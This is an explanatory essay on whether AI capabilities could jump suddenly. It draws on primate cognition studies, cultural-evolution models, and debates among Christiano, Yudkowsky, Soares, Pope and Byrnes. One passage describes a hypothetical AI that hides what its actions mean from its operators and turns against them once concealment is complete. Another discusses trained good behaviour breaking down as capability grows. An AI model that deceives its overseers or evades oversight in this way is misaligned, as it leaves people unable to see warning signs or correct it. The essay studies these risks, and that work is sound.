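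To answer the first question, Ngo considered three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He said his estimates of which mattered most were very rough.

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Chance that it is the main reason | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without human-level general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise suddenly |
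| Natural selection did not directly favour them | 45% | Christiano may be right |
| They are too complex to acquire without human-level general and social skills | 15% | Developers may add important skills quickly once others are in place |

Culture could become useful quite suddenly because small improvements in copying can greatly extend how long a skill is passed on. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners lasts an average of ten attempts, including the one that fails. Raising the chance to 95% doubles the average to twenty.

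Natural selection might also have failed to favour culture even where it would have been useful. A mutation that helps an animal speak does little good if no others can understand it, and listeners who trust a speaker risk being deceived. Ngo pointed out that altruism evolved despite similar obstacles, perhaps starting among relatives. Still, he found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

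On the second question, Ngo doubted that researchers would notice every important idea. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised simple versions of them in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

Overlooking an idea may matter more in AI than in other fields because computing power keeps growing. If new ideas mainly replace computing power, its steady growth will smooth out the effects of irregular discoveries. But if ideas mainly help developers use computing power better, a late discovery could produce a much bigger jump than an early one. Ngo guessed that AI had moved from the first situation towards the second. So he thought AI Impacts' finding that discontinuities are rare in technology was somewhat misleading. He suggested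 looking instead at fields where an essential resource was quickly getting cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing.

### Shah's response

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that Ngo's questions missed the point of Christiano's argument. Shah wrote that simple changes to apes must have existed, or humans would not have evolved. He also said the argument does not depend on developers being good at finding such changes. Even if they searched as blindly as natural selection does, Shah would expect continuous progress as long as they judged every system by its usefulness. He thought deeper understanding could make jumps more likely, as it did with nuclear weapons.

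He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually fast because physics involves so much mathematics. Judged only on algebra, the student seems to have made a sudden leap. But the student had been trying to learn physics, so it would be odd to blame the leap on a mistake in how the student learned algebra.

Ngo used "simple changes" to mean changes that a fairly short period of selection for culture, perhaps 100,000 years, could produce. He suggested imagining someone breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected this progress to be much more continuous than human evolution was, provided the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt.

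Shah's version of the argument can hold even if developers overlook good ideas for years. But it depends heavily on developers selecting for the ability in question, and they may not.

### Abilities that nobody measures

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a forum post critical of Christiano's essay, points out that AI researchers have mostly optimised narrow substitutes for intelligence, such as skill at a particular game. It also argues that if small genetic changes produced a rapid gain in ability, there must be "cliffs", places where a slightly different design is much more capable. Developers who aim for ability may be especially likely to reach them. A commenter replied that natural selection may have made fast but continuous progress once it began to favour general intelligence, in which case the rapid gain is not evidence of cliffs.

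Ngo worried that developers may be unable to specify the abilities they want, even if they know what those are. GPT-3's developers, for example, trained it to predict text and hoped that other skills would follow. By Christiano's own reasoning, an ability that training does not select for could change abruptly. Christiano acknowledged that this often happens within a single training process, but said it does not happen across the field, because other researchers have a reason to work on a valuable ability that one company's model lacks. Ngo replied that this might change as AI systems become more sophisticated and apply what they learn more widely.

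Christiano's answer works best for abilities that customers will pay for, and it does not work for abilities that developers never wanted. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from the people running it. It might behave well because it expects to get caught, whereas a slightly better one that can hide everything might act against them. A gradual improvement in the ability to hide would then cause a sudden change in behaviour, and developers might see no warning. So AI could become dangerous suddenly even if its usefulness grew steadily.

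Other abilities may be worth little until several parts work together. Suppose an AI has to complete five steps to finish a job. If it gets each step right half the time, it finishes 3% of jobs. At 90% per step it finishes 59%, and at 99% it finishes 95%. If it cannot do one of the steps, it finishes no jobs, however good it is at the other four.

But a person can do the missing step. If the AI gets each of the other four right 90% of the time and the person never fails, together they finish 66% of jobs. Ngo notes that people can fill gaps in an AI's abilities, while an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive. Developers can therefore sell an incomplete system and use the money to work on what it lacks. Christiano also expected that by the time AI could do a job without people, having people involved would improve the work only modestly.

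Yudkowsky proposed a harder case in November 2021. Human ancestors were slower than cheetahs, and people became faster than cheetahs only by inventing fast machines. An investor who cared only about speed would have paid for better muscles and tendons and ignored human brains until very late. Similarly, an early version of general AI might be worse than specialised robots at their jobs, and attract little investment, until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

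Christiano replied that the comparison leaves out the engineers who design robots and AI systems, who have no counterpart in evolution. He thought even a mediocre general AI would be very valuable if it could help them, and he expected it to do so for years before it became powerful enough to take over the world. A commenter on *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* thinks this would also apply to an entirely new kind of AI. The commenter expects someone with far more computing power than a single gaming chip to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligent AI on one such chip.

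This reply seems right for most abilities that help with research, because developers want them and incomplete versions are useful. It offers little reassurance about an AI's ability to deceive its developers, because they do not want that ability and may not be able to measure it.

### When natural selection began to favour reasoning

Christiano's explanation requires that selection for general reasoning was weak in the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees and became strong only in hominins. Studies of wild apes could test part of this. If chimpanzees that are better at solving problems or learning from others raise no more young than the rest, selection for those abilities is probably weak today. Researchers would need to control for health, since a healthy animal may both learn better and have more offspring. Selection on living chimpanzees may also differ from selection on the common ancestor.

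Fossils could show whether brains stayed roughly ape-sized for a long time after the split and began to grow when tools or a new way of life made reasoning more valuable. But brains might also have grown because food became easier to get. Genetic evidence could help if variants that improve reasoning spread unusually quickly among hominins but not among earlier apes, though it is often hard to tell which of a gene's effects natural selection favoured.

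Breeding experiments would test more directly whether natural selection had missed easy improvements. Researchers could take a fast-breeding social animal and, in each generation, breed the individuals that learn best from others. Suppose half the variation in this ability comes from genetic differences that parents pass on, and the chosen parents score, on average, one standard deviation above the population average. The ability would then rise by about half a standard deviation per generation, or five standard deviations in ten generations, until useful variation began to run out. A large gain in social learning, without much change in other mental abilities, would suggest that natural selection could have produced better cultural skills long before it did.

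Evidence that selection for reasoning started late would not be enough to show that Christiano is right, because hominins could still have crossed a threshold afterwards. Steady improvement in reasoning once selection for it became strong would support his explanation, while a leap in ability under roughly constant selection would support Yudkowsky's. If natural selection had strongly favoured general reasoning in another animal lineage for tens of millions of years without producing anything like human abilities, the change in selection that Christiano proposes would no longer seem enough to explain the gap.

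## The case that culture, more than brains, made the gap

Nobody, however clever, could build a nuclear reactor from scratch, because it depends on discoveries that many people made over centuries. Chimpanzees have no comparable stock of knowledge. Some researchers therefore attribute most of the human-chimpanzee gap to cumulative culture, which is learned knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations. If they are right, a slightly better brain was not enough to produce the gap, and a slightly better AI might not produce a similar leap in ability.

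### Learning from others

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) proposes that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and working out what they want. It calls this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the skills appear early in childhood and let children absorb what their group knows, and most other human abilities, such as mathematics, grow out of that knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. The rival general intelligence hypothesis holds that larger brains made humans better at every kind of thinking, including memory, planning and reasoning about objects.

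Robin Hanson took a related position in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He pointed out that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and about every thousand years once they farmed. Since industry began, the world economy has doubled about every 15 years. Farming and industry spread too recently for much larger brains to explain them. Hanson gave most of the credit to useful innovations that people shared and built on. He also liked the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's view that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He therefore expected AI to advance by accumulating many pieces of knowledge.

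### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann and colleagues tested the two hypotheses by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach something. In the social learning task, a person showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, and the child or ape then tried to solve it. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on the physical tasks as on the social ones.

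| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children got about twice as many of the social tasks right. About two thirds of their lead in the social average comes from social learning, which each participant attempted only three times. The apes also had to learn from a human instead of another ape. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that this mattered.

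They also consider a different explanation. The children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about physical causes, so humans may be especially good at understanding causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts. That would be a more general ability than learning from others.

The age difference makes the comparison harder to interpret. The children were toddlers, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child would easily beat the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. The cultural intelligence hypothesis attributes that later lead to what children learn from other people, but children's brains also keep developing, and a test of toddlers can't separate the two causes.

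Results from monkeys are another reason for caution. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tasks, which surprised the researchers. Monkeys and apes may be similar in these abilities, or the tasks may be too easy or too crude to detect differences in general intelligence. In the second case, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence.

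### Puzzle boxes

Culture accumulates only if later learners build on what earlier ones worked out. In 2012, Dean, Kendal and colleagues published an experiment on this, *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. They gave animals and children a box with three stages, each of which required the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

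After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four more had reached the second. No capuchin monkey reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached it within two and a half hours. Nine of those 15 had received spoken instructions from other children, such as which button to push, compared with one of the other 20. The children also gave one another stickers 215 times, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away any food.

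Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity together, but they had not tested whether a child could solve the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, including Dean, ran that test in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) and found that children could reach the last stage without help. The children in the first experiment may well have learned from one another, but a child alone could discover everything needed to solve the box.

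The chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner raised a different problem in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*. The apes were working for food and the children were not, and she wondered whether the children would have shared so easily if the reward had been sweets. She thought cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, but she didn't think the experiment showed that chimpanzees lack it completely.

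Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others a skill they fail to invent themselves. For *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) put a peanut dispenser in the enclosures of two groups totaling 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring while putting the ball in, and let it close. None of the chimpanzees managed this in three months.

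The researchers then taught one female in each group to use the dispenser. Over the next two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned, all of them after watching it work at least nine times. But one chimpanzee watched 406 successful attempts and never got the dispenser to work. The researchers could not tell whether the learners had copied the whole sequence of actions or picked up only part of it, such as which objects mattered.

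Bumblebees can do something similar. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, made a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Moving the blue tab alone earned no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. But when 15 bees foraged alongside a trained bee for up to about 13 hours each, five learned to open the box. All five had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, so the learners may have picked it up by following closely behind.

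So humans are not the only species that can learn from others what they don't discover alone. However, people designed both devices and taught the first animals to use them, and neither experiment tested whether the animals could improve on what they learned. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports on a task closer to human history. Four chimpanzees at the same Zambian sanctuary did not learn to make stone flakes from human demonstrations.

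Wild chimpanzees in different places use different techniques for cracking nuts and collecting honey. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that some of these techniques built up through successive improvements. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* takes his case seriously, but notes that researchers have inferred this history from local differences and have not observed it. Humans seem to be set apart by how quickly and reliably they learn from one another, and by how much they add to what they learn.

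### How know-how and brains could have grown together

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that culture and brains drove each other's growth. In a group that knows how to hunt, cook and find water, people who learn these skills well tend to raise more children. Natural selection then favours better learners, who usually need larger brains. Better learners preserve more know-how and add to it, which makes learning well even more useful.

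This feedback loop is hard to start. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and learning from others brings little benefit when they know very little. But the group will go on knowing little until its members get better at learning. Henrich suggests that early hominins overcame this problem partly because they moved from the trees to the ground. Their hands were free for tools, they could find tools that others had left behind, and predators drove them into larger groups, where there was more to copy. Lasting bonds between mates gave children more relatives to learn from, and these relatives helped feed them while their brains grew. Henrich calls this account quite speculative.

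He and his colleagues tested the loop in a computer simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018). The simulated individuals learn either alone or from others. Larger brains can hold more useful knowledge but make it harder to survive. The researchers counted culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone.

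Whether culture became cumulative depended mainly on how accurately individuals copied. When every individual started out learning from others, cumulative culture and large brains evolved under many conditions, as long as copying was more than 85% accurate. If every individual instead started out learning alone, which the researchers thought more realistic, copying had to be almost perfect. They acknowledged that their assumptions made social learning especially difficult, so these thresholds may be too high. Cumulative culture also evolved more easily if the ancestors were already fairly good at solving problems alone, because otherwise there was little worth copying.

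*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also found the loop plausible in simulations. These models show that the loop could have worked, but not that it caused human brains to grow.

If the loop did operate, the effects of culture and brains are hard to separate. Selection for learning from others may also make animals better at thinking alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans from two species. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from one another. In the zoos, where both species lived in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. In the same way, culture could have given humans better brains as well as more knowledge.

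### When copying becomes good enough

More accurate copying also has a large effect in a model where brain size doesn't change. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a group that starts with two of ten basic skills. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents another basic skill, combines two skills, modifies one or loses one. The more accurate the copying, the less often the group loses skills. Lewis and Laland found that a small improvement in accuracy could be enough for culture to accumulate, whereas the rate of inventing new basic skills hardly mattered.

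Experiments with people also support this view. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers made things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets, each volunteer learning from earlier ones. The products were more likely to keep improving when the volunteers could use teaching or language.

A calculation shows how a small change in copying can matter so much. Suppose one unit of knowledge is what one generation could work out with no help from the past. Each generation retains a fraction *f* of what the last one knew, works out one new unit from scratch, and adds new knowledge equal to 5% of what the last one knew by improving and combining old ideas. If the last generation knew *K* units, the next will know (*f* + 0.05)*K* + 1.

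When *f* is below 0.95, each generation forgets more old knowledge than it gains by building on it, so the total levels off at 1/(0.95 − *f*). At 0.95 or above, knowledge keeps growing. The table shows how much a group would know if it started with nothing.

| Fraction retained | Knowledge after 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 units | 7 units |
| 90% | 20 units | 20 units |
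| 94% | 63 units | 100 units |
| 95% | 100 units | 1,000 units |
| 96% | 170 units | 2.1 million units |

A group that retains 80% of its knowledge each generation has only about seven generations' worth after 1,000 generations. After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, a group that retains 96% knows less than three times as much as one that retains 94%. After 1,000 generations, it knows about 21,000 times as much. Real knowledge would not grow so smoothly, but the example shows that crossing a threshold need not cause a sudden jump in what a group can do.

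### Whether AI could make a similar jump

The forum post *Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* argues that AI is unlikely to repeat the human leap. Chimpanzees had no body of culture to learn from, so there was little selection for better cultural learning, and without better learners they could not build up such a body. Language models have had a huge amount of human writing to learn from since the beginning, and developers have always had a reason to make them better at using it. That body of writing will not grow dramatically until AI systems add a lot to it themselves. The post therefore treats the human-chimpanzee gap as only weak evidence for a fast takeoff. It says a sudden, large improvement in AI's ability to use human knowledge is possible but unlikely, because language models had been improving steadily.

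Vinding similarly argued that humans were the first to build on earlier technology, and that later minds can only improve on this. An AI that accumulates knowledge slightly faster than people would join a civilisation already accumulating it. The AI might be as useful as a brilliant colleague who is easy to copy, but it would not leave everyone else behind as humans did chimpanzees.

The calculation supports part of this. Better copying can't speed up growth indefinitely, because no group can retain more than 100% of its knowledge, and at 100% knowledge grows by about 5% a generation. But improvements after the threshold can still speed up growth a great deal. Raising retention from 96% to 98% roughly triples the long-run growth rate, from 1% to 3% a generation.

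History also suggests that culture can speed up sharply more than once. On Hanson's figures, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and more than 60 times faster again with industry, and people were already accumulating culture before either change. AI might cause another such speedup.

Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can accept that culture made most of the gap and still see the gap as a warning. If some biological change, perhaps a modest one, made hominins good enough at learning from one another for culture to accumulate, then the human lineage crossed a threshold, even if the important ability was copying rather than reasoning. This is a good reason to think AI development could contain thresholds too. But our species spent most of its history without farming, so crossing this threshold did not have overwhelming effects within a few lifetimes.

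AI could go through a similar process much faster. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die. Much of what an AI system works out during a task is also lost when the task ends, unless the system writes it down or its developers train on it. If thousands of copies could add what they learn to a common store that every copy could use, their experience would build up. If an AI "generation" lasted one day, 1,000 generations would take less than three years.

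Sharing of knowledge between copies of an AI might develop gradually, because developers already train new models partly on the output of older ones. Fast sharing helps only if the copies learn something useful, since a shared store would pass on their mistakes just as accurately. Developers can test for a transition to fast sharing by measuring how much one copy's experience improves the others' performance.

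## The case that evolution is the wrong comparison for training an AI

Some researchers think that training an AI is less like the evolution of a species than like one person's learning from birth to adulthood. If they are right, humans' sudden lead over chimpanzees gives little reason to expect a trained model's abilities to rise suddenly.

### Who designs the learning algorithm

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes objects to the comparison because he doubts that human-level AI will come from a process that combines three features. First, people write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches automatically for an inner one. Second, the search does most of the design work, so nobody understands how the inner algorithm works. Third, the inner algorithm can think without further help from the search, just as a person can answer a hard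 question without further evolution.

Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves rather than find it through a search that resembles evolution. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, but they did not breed thousands of flying machines and keep the best. People had written every important learning algorithm he knew of in AI, and automated searches had only adjusted settings within those designs.

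He argues that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs can run thousands of times a second and has to capture countless details of how trucks look. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer but rests on a few general principles, such as that things close together in space and time tend to be related.

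Slow tests would also limit how much information the search gains. Byrnes thinks each candidate would need at least weeks or months to learn about the world from scratch. If each test takes a month, and developers test 1,000 designs at a time and keep the best, each round supplies about 10 bits of information, so ten years would supply about 1,200 bits. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, though only some of them concern the brain. Byrnes concludes that developers would instead study each result and work out what to change.

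He also expects an algorithm found by search to run slowly. If a network needs memory that its designers did not provide, it may have to imitate it by multiplying large tables of numbers, which could take many orders of magnitude longer than using the computer's own memory. Designers could avoid some of this slowdown by choosing networks whose basic operations suit the hardware.

Byrnes said his case was probably weakest for systems like the language model GPT-3. Training gave GPT-3 a great deal of knowledge and a limited ability to learn from the text in its prompt. He accepted that the comparison with evolution might hold if gradient descent could produce a model that kept extending its own knowledge. He doubted that it would, partly because a model that already has the knowledge in a textbook gains little from being able to learn it. He also thought developers would find it easier to keep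 training a model while people used it than to give it a second, entirely different way to learn.

This part of his argument looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Language models can do many software tasks that take people hours, and the models have to work things out along the way.

### The sharp left turn

Soares makes the best-known forecast based on the comparison in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He guesses that some AI will eventually become able to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats, a change he calls a "sharp left turn". Humans, similarly, reached the Moon even though natural selection had never selected for skill at rocket engineering.

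The second half of the forecast is about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because these led to offspring. When humans came to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares expects the good behaviour that developers train into an AI to break down in a similar way, at the same time as its abilities suddenly improve. He thinks that many kinds of training lead an AI to the same accurate ways of thinking, but that nothing comparable leads it to the goals people want.

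He does not mean that the AI must rewrite itself, since humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains. He mentions the replies he usually hears, including that culture made the difference, but chooses not to argue with them, so the essay is better as a statement of the forecast than as a defence of it.

### Pope's explanation of the human leap

Pope answered in 2023 that the human leap had a specific cause, which AI development lacks. His argument runs as follows:

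1. Brains learn far faster than genomes change. At two updates a second, which Pope considers conservative, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection adjusts the species' genes once in that time.
2. In most animals, death wipes out all this learning, and only genes carry information to the next generation.
3. Human culture preserved some of it. If only one part in 10,000 survived, each generation would still pass on about 120,000 updates, so Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.
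4. Progress therefore sped up enormously once culture could accumulate, even though individual brains had been improving smoothly.
5. Gradient descent changes the model itself, and developers keep the result. They have no comparable store of lost learning to release.

Pope's speed estimate counts one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. He thinks brain updates are probably worth more, but nobody has a common unit for the two, and much of what people learn is trivial or already known to their neighbours. His conclusion that culture changed the pace does not depend on the exact figure, because culture would still be over 100 times faster than genes if each update it preserved were worth only a thousandth of a generation.

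The argument's last step needs more care, because developers usually train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses so much more computation than the one before that reusing the old work would add little. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the largest runs from all previous years together used only a quarter as much compute as this year's largest run, so even perfect reuse would add just 25%.

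This leaves out the computation that companies use to run their models for customers. Most of what models work out as they run is also lost. If running the models took ten times as much computation as training them, and developers found a way to turn all of it into lasting knowledge, the computation that goes into such knowledge would rise elevenfold. That could matter a great deal, but it is far less than the billionfold difference Pope sees between brains and natural selection.

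Pope says that repeating the human leap would require developers to give an inner learner billions of times more resources than the outer search, and then leave it unsupervised. One existing method that learns at two levels used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost no computation in the inner loop.

Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs contribute to AI research or gather their own training data. But he expects either process to be less abrupt than the move from genes to culture, and he sees no reason for alignment to fail at the same moment.

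### Does knowing the cause remove the evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objected that an inner learner would only have to be better than the outer search at the things that matter, and would not need billions of times more resources. He also thought the human leap remained some evidence against gradual AI progress, even if Pope had explained it correctly. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, he reasoned, people would surely have taken that as a sign that AI would progress gradually.

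Pope replied in the comments that, in Soares's view, the human leap was almost certain if general features of learning cause such leaps, and almost impossible if they don't. The leap would then be very strong evidence that they do. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain either way, because evolution wasted so much learning. That would make the likelihood ratio about 1, so the leap would be almost no evidence for or against this.

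The leap can be evidence, as Mowshowitz argues, and still barely matter, as Pope argues. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that general features exist that would make a leap certain. If the leap had a 99% chance of happening without them, learning that it happened raises that 20% to only about 20.2%. If it had a 50% chance without them, the 20% rises to about 33%. Mowshowitz accepted that if the leap was bound to happen, people should discuss its causes instead of citing it as evidence, but he added that for most people those causes are far from obvious before they look at what happened.

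Byrnes returned to the subject in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025). He agreed with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons, but he thought Pope had explained only part of how human knowledge grows. People pass ideas on, but they also pick out the ones that make sense and build on them. For example, a group of mathematicians can spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes said that the public models of the time could pass ideas on but had little ability to select them and build on them. He expected a large change once AI could do all of this in any subject, probably over a couple of years and not in a single training run.

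Byrnes removed natural selection from the comparison by imagining a designer, Ev, who writes the human learning algorithm 100,000 years ago, gives people drives such as hunger and pain, and leaves. When she returns, she finds video games, contraceptives and ice cream. Byrnes thinks she would be even more astonished after another 100,000 years, so he denies that humans benefited only from a one-time gain from learning that had previously been wasted. The story gives good reason to expect surprises from any system that keeps learning without supervision, but weaker reason to expect them quickly, since Ev was away for 100,000 years and Byrnes grants that developers can watch their systems much more closely.

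### What fits in a genome

The size of a genome limits how much evolution can build into a brain. The human genome has 3 billion letters, which take up about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each. GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion weights, according to an unofficial estimate. At two bytes each, they take up about 3,600 gigabytes, or 4,800 times as much as the genome.

Byrnes infers that almost everything an adult knows comes from learning. The outer part of the human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and the human genome would have to be over 130,000 times larger to specify even one byte for each. He later added that the number of synapses doesn't directly give the amount of stored knowledge, but he thinks the conclusion holds even under very cautious assumptions. On this view, evolution produced a way of learning, whereas a model's weights hold mostly knowledge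 and so correspond to what a person has learned.

The same numbers can also be used to support the comparison with evolution. A learning algorithm as large as the whole human genome would fill only about 0.02% of GPT-4's weights, so gradient descent has plenty of room to store one alongside the model's knowledge. Byrnes answers that brains had to learn because the genome was too small to supply the knowledge from the start. A model with thousands of gigabytes to fill is under less pressure to become a good learner. We can therefore conclude from these sizes that training stores far more than evolution could, but not whether it has also produced a new way of learning.

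### A sudden takeoff without the comparison

Byrnes rejects evolution as a model of AI development but still expects a very sudden takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple because it fits in the genome. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that people could discover a similarly powerful algorithm and write it themselves.

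Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent, because they get most of their ability by imitating human text. A brain-like AI would have to develop human understanding from scratch. It would seem unimpressive until it was nearly there, then pass human level with little further work, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes guesses that going from a clearly relevant AI to a superintelligent one would take at most two years and 30 person-years of research. The AI would not need to improve itself, and training it might take only about as much hardware as one gaming computer. He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

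A short algorithm may still be hard to find or make useful. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet the models took many years of research to reach their present abilities. In July 2026, Byrnes replied to a similar point by arguing that language models went through a long series of improvements because they depend on data and computation, and that a brain-like AI would not need the same series. Nobody has built such an AI, so his estimates rest mainly on his understanding of the brain.

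Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had found the algorithm already. He admitted that highly profitable technologies are seldom delayed for years by the lack of a breakthrough that someone could have made earlier, but he gave a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also pointed out that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

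Byrnes expects people to find the new algorithm, using language models as everyday research aids, like search engines. If the models contribute much more than that, the discovery may come as part of a more gradual speedup in research. He replies that this would hardly matter to his argument, which is about what happens after the discovery.

### Animals and ghosts

Developers first pretrain a language model by having it learn to predict enormous amounts of text. AI researchers disagree about what pretraining corresponds to in nature. In 2025, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models depend too heavily on human data. According to *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, he objected that such data is finite and biased.

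Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded that October in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*. He argued that a network with billions of parameters has to start from scratch unless it has a rich source of information. Evolution gives animals a starting point. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, but developers can train on the internet instead, so he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". In an interview with Patel later that month, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Karpathy said that "we're not doing training by evolution". He said developers train models to imitate people, so they are building something more like ghosts than animals. These statements are compatible, because pretraining can provide a starting point, as evolution does, without working in the same way.

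Patel suggested that evolution is closer to finding a way of learning, because it has to compress everything into so little DNA. As Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy agreed that DNA includes learning algorithms, but said that developers want to build useful things, not animals. He also thought that animals use reinforcement learning for things like motor skills, but not for tasks that need intelligence. Mowshowitz disagreed because he finds he predicts people better when he assumes they also use reinforcement learning for thinking.

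| | Evolution | One person's lifetime | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | Connections in the brain | The model's weights |
| Starting point | Earlier genomes | A brain that evolution shaped | Random numbers |
| What guides the changes | Survival and reproduction | Senses, rewards and other people | Text that people wrote |
| Size of the result | 0.75 gigabytes | Unknown | About 3,600 gigabytes for GPT-4 |
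| What becomes of it | Offspring inherit it | Most of it disappears at death | Developers can copy it exactly |

Like evolution, pretraining supplies a starting point for later learning, and like a lifetime, it stores a great deal of knowledge. It resembles neither in the last row, which matters most for takeoff speed because Pope traces the human leap to learning that had previously been lost at death.

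### When AI does the research

An AI that did AI research would again create an outer and an inner loop. It would propose a new learning algorithm in the outer loop, and a training run would test it in the inner loop. People might not understand the algorithms it wrote, so an automated process could become the lead designer, contrary to what Byrnes expected in 2021.

But the outer loop would use more of the available information than evolution did. Natural selection responds only to how many offspring each animal leaves. An AI doing the research could read the full record of an experiment, work out why it failed and use the answer in the next one. The AI could therefore get much more than 10 bits from a round of tests.

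Mowshowitz sees a closer resemblance to culture. He compares AIs that improve other AIs to people who work out how to teach one another, and AIs that produce training data to parents who pass on what they know. Pope rates the similarity as low for AI research and moderate for training data. He notes that people never learned to redesign their own brains, so human history has no example of the feedback that AI research might create.

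Mowshowitz also asked why many copies of an AI, doing research at machine speed, would not make progress orders of magnitude faster. He expects a few years in which AI speeds up the work, then months in which people are mostly uninvolved. If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly and people take as long as before over the rest, research goes ten times as fast. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast, so gradual automation can produce a sharp speedup near the end.

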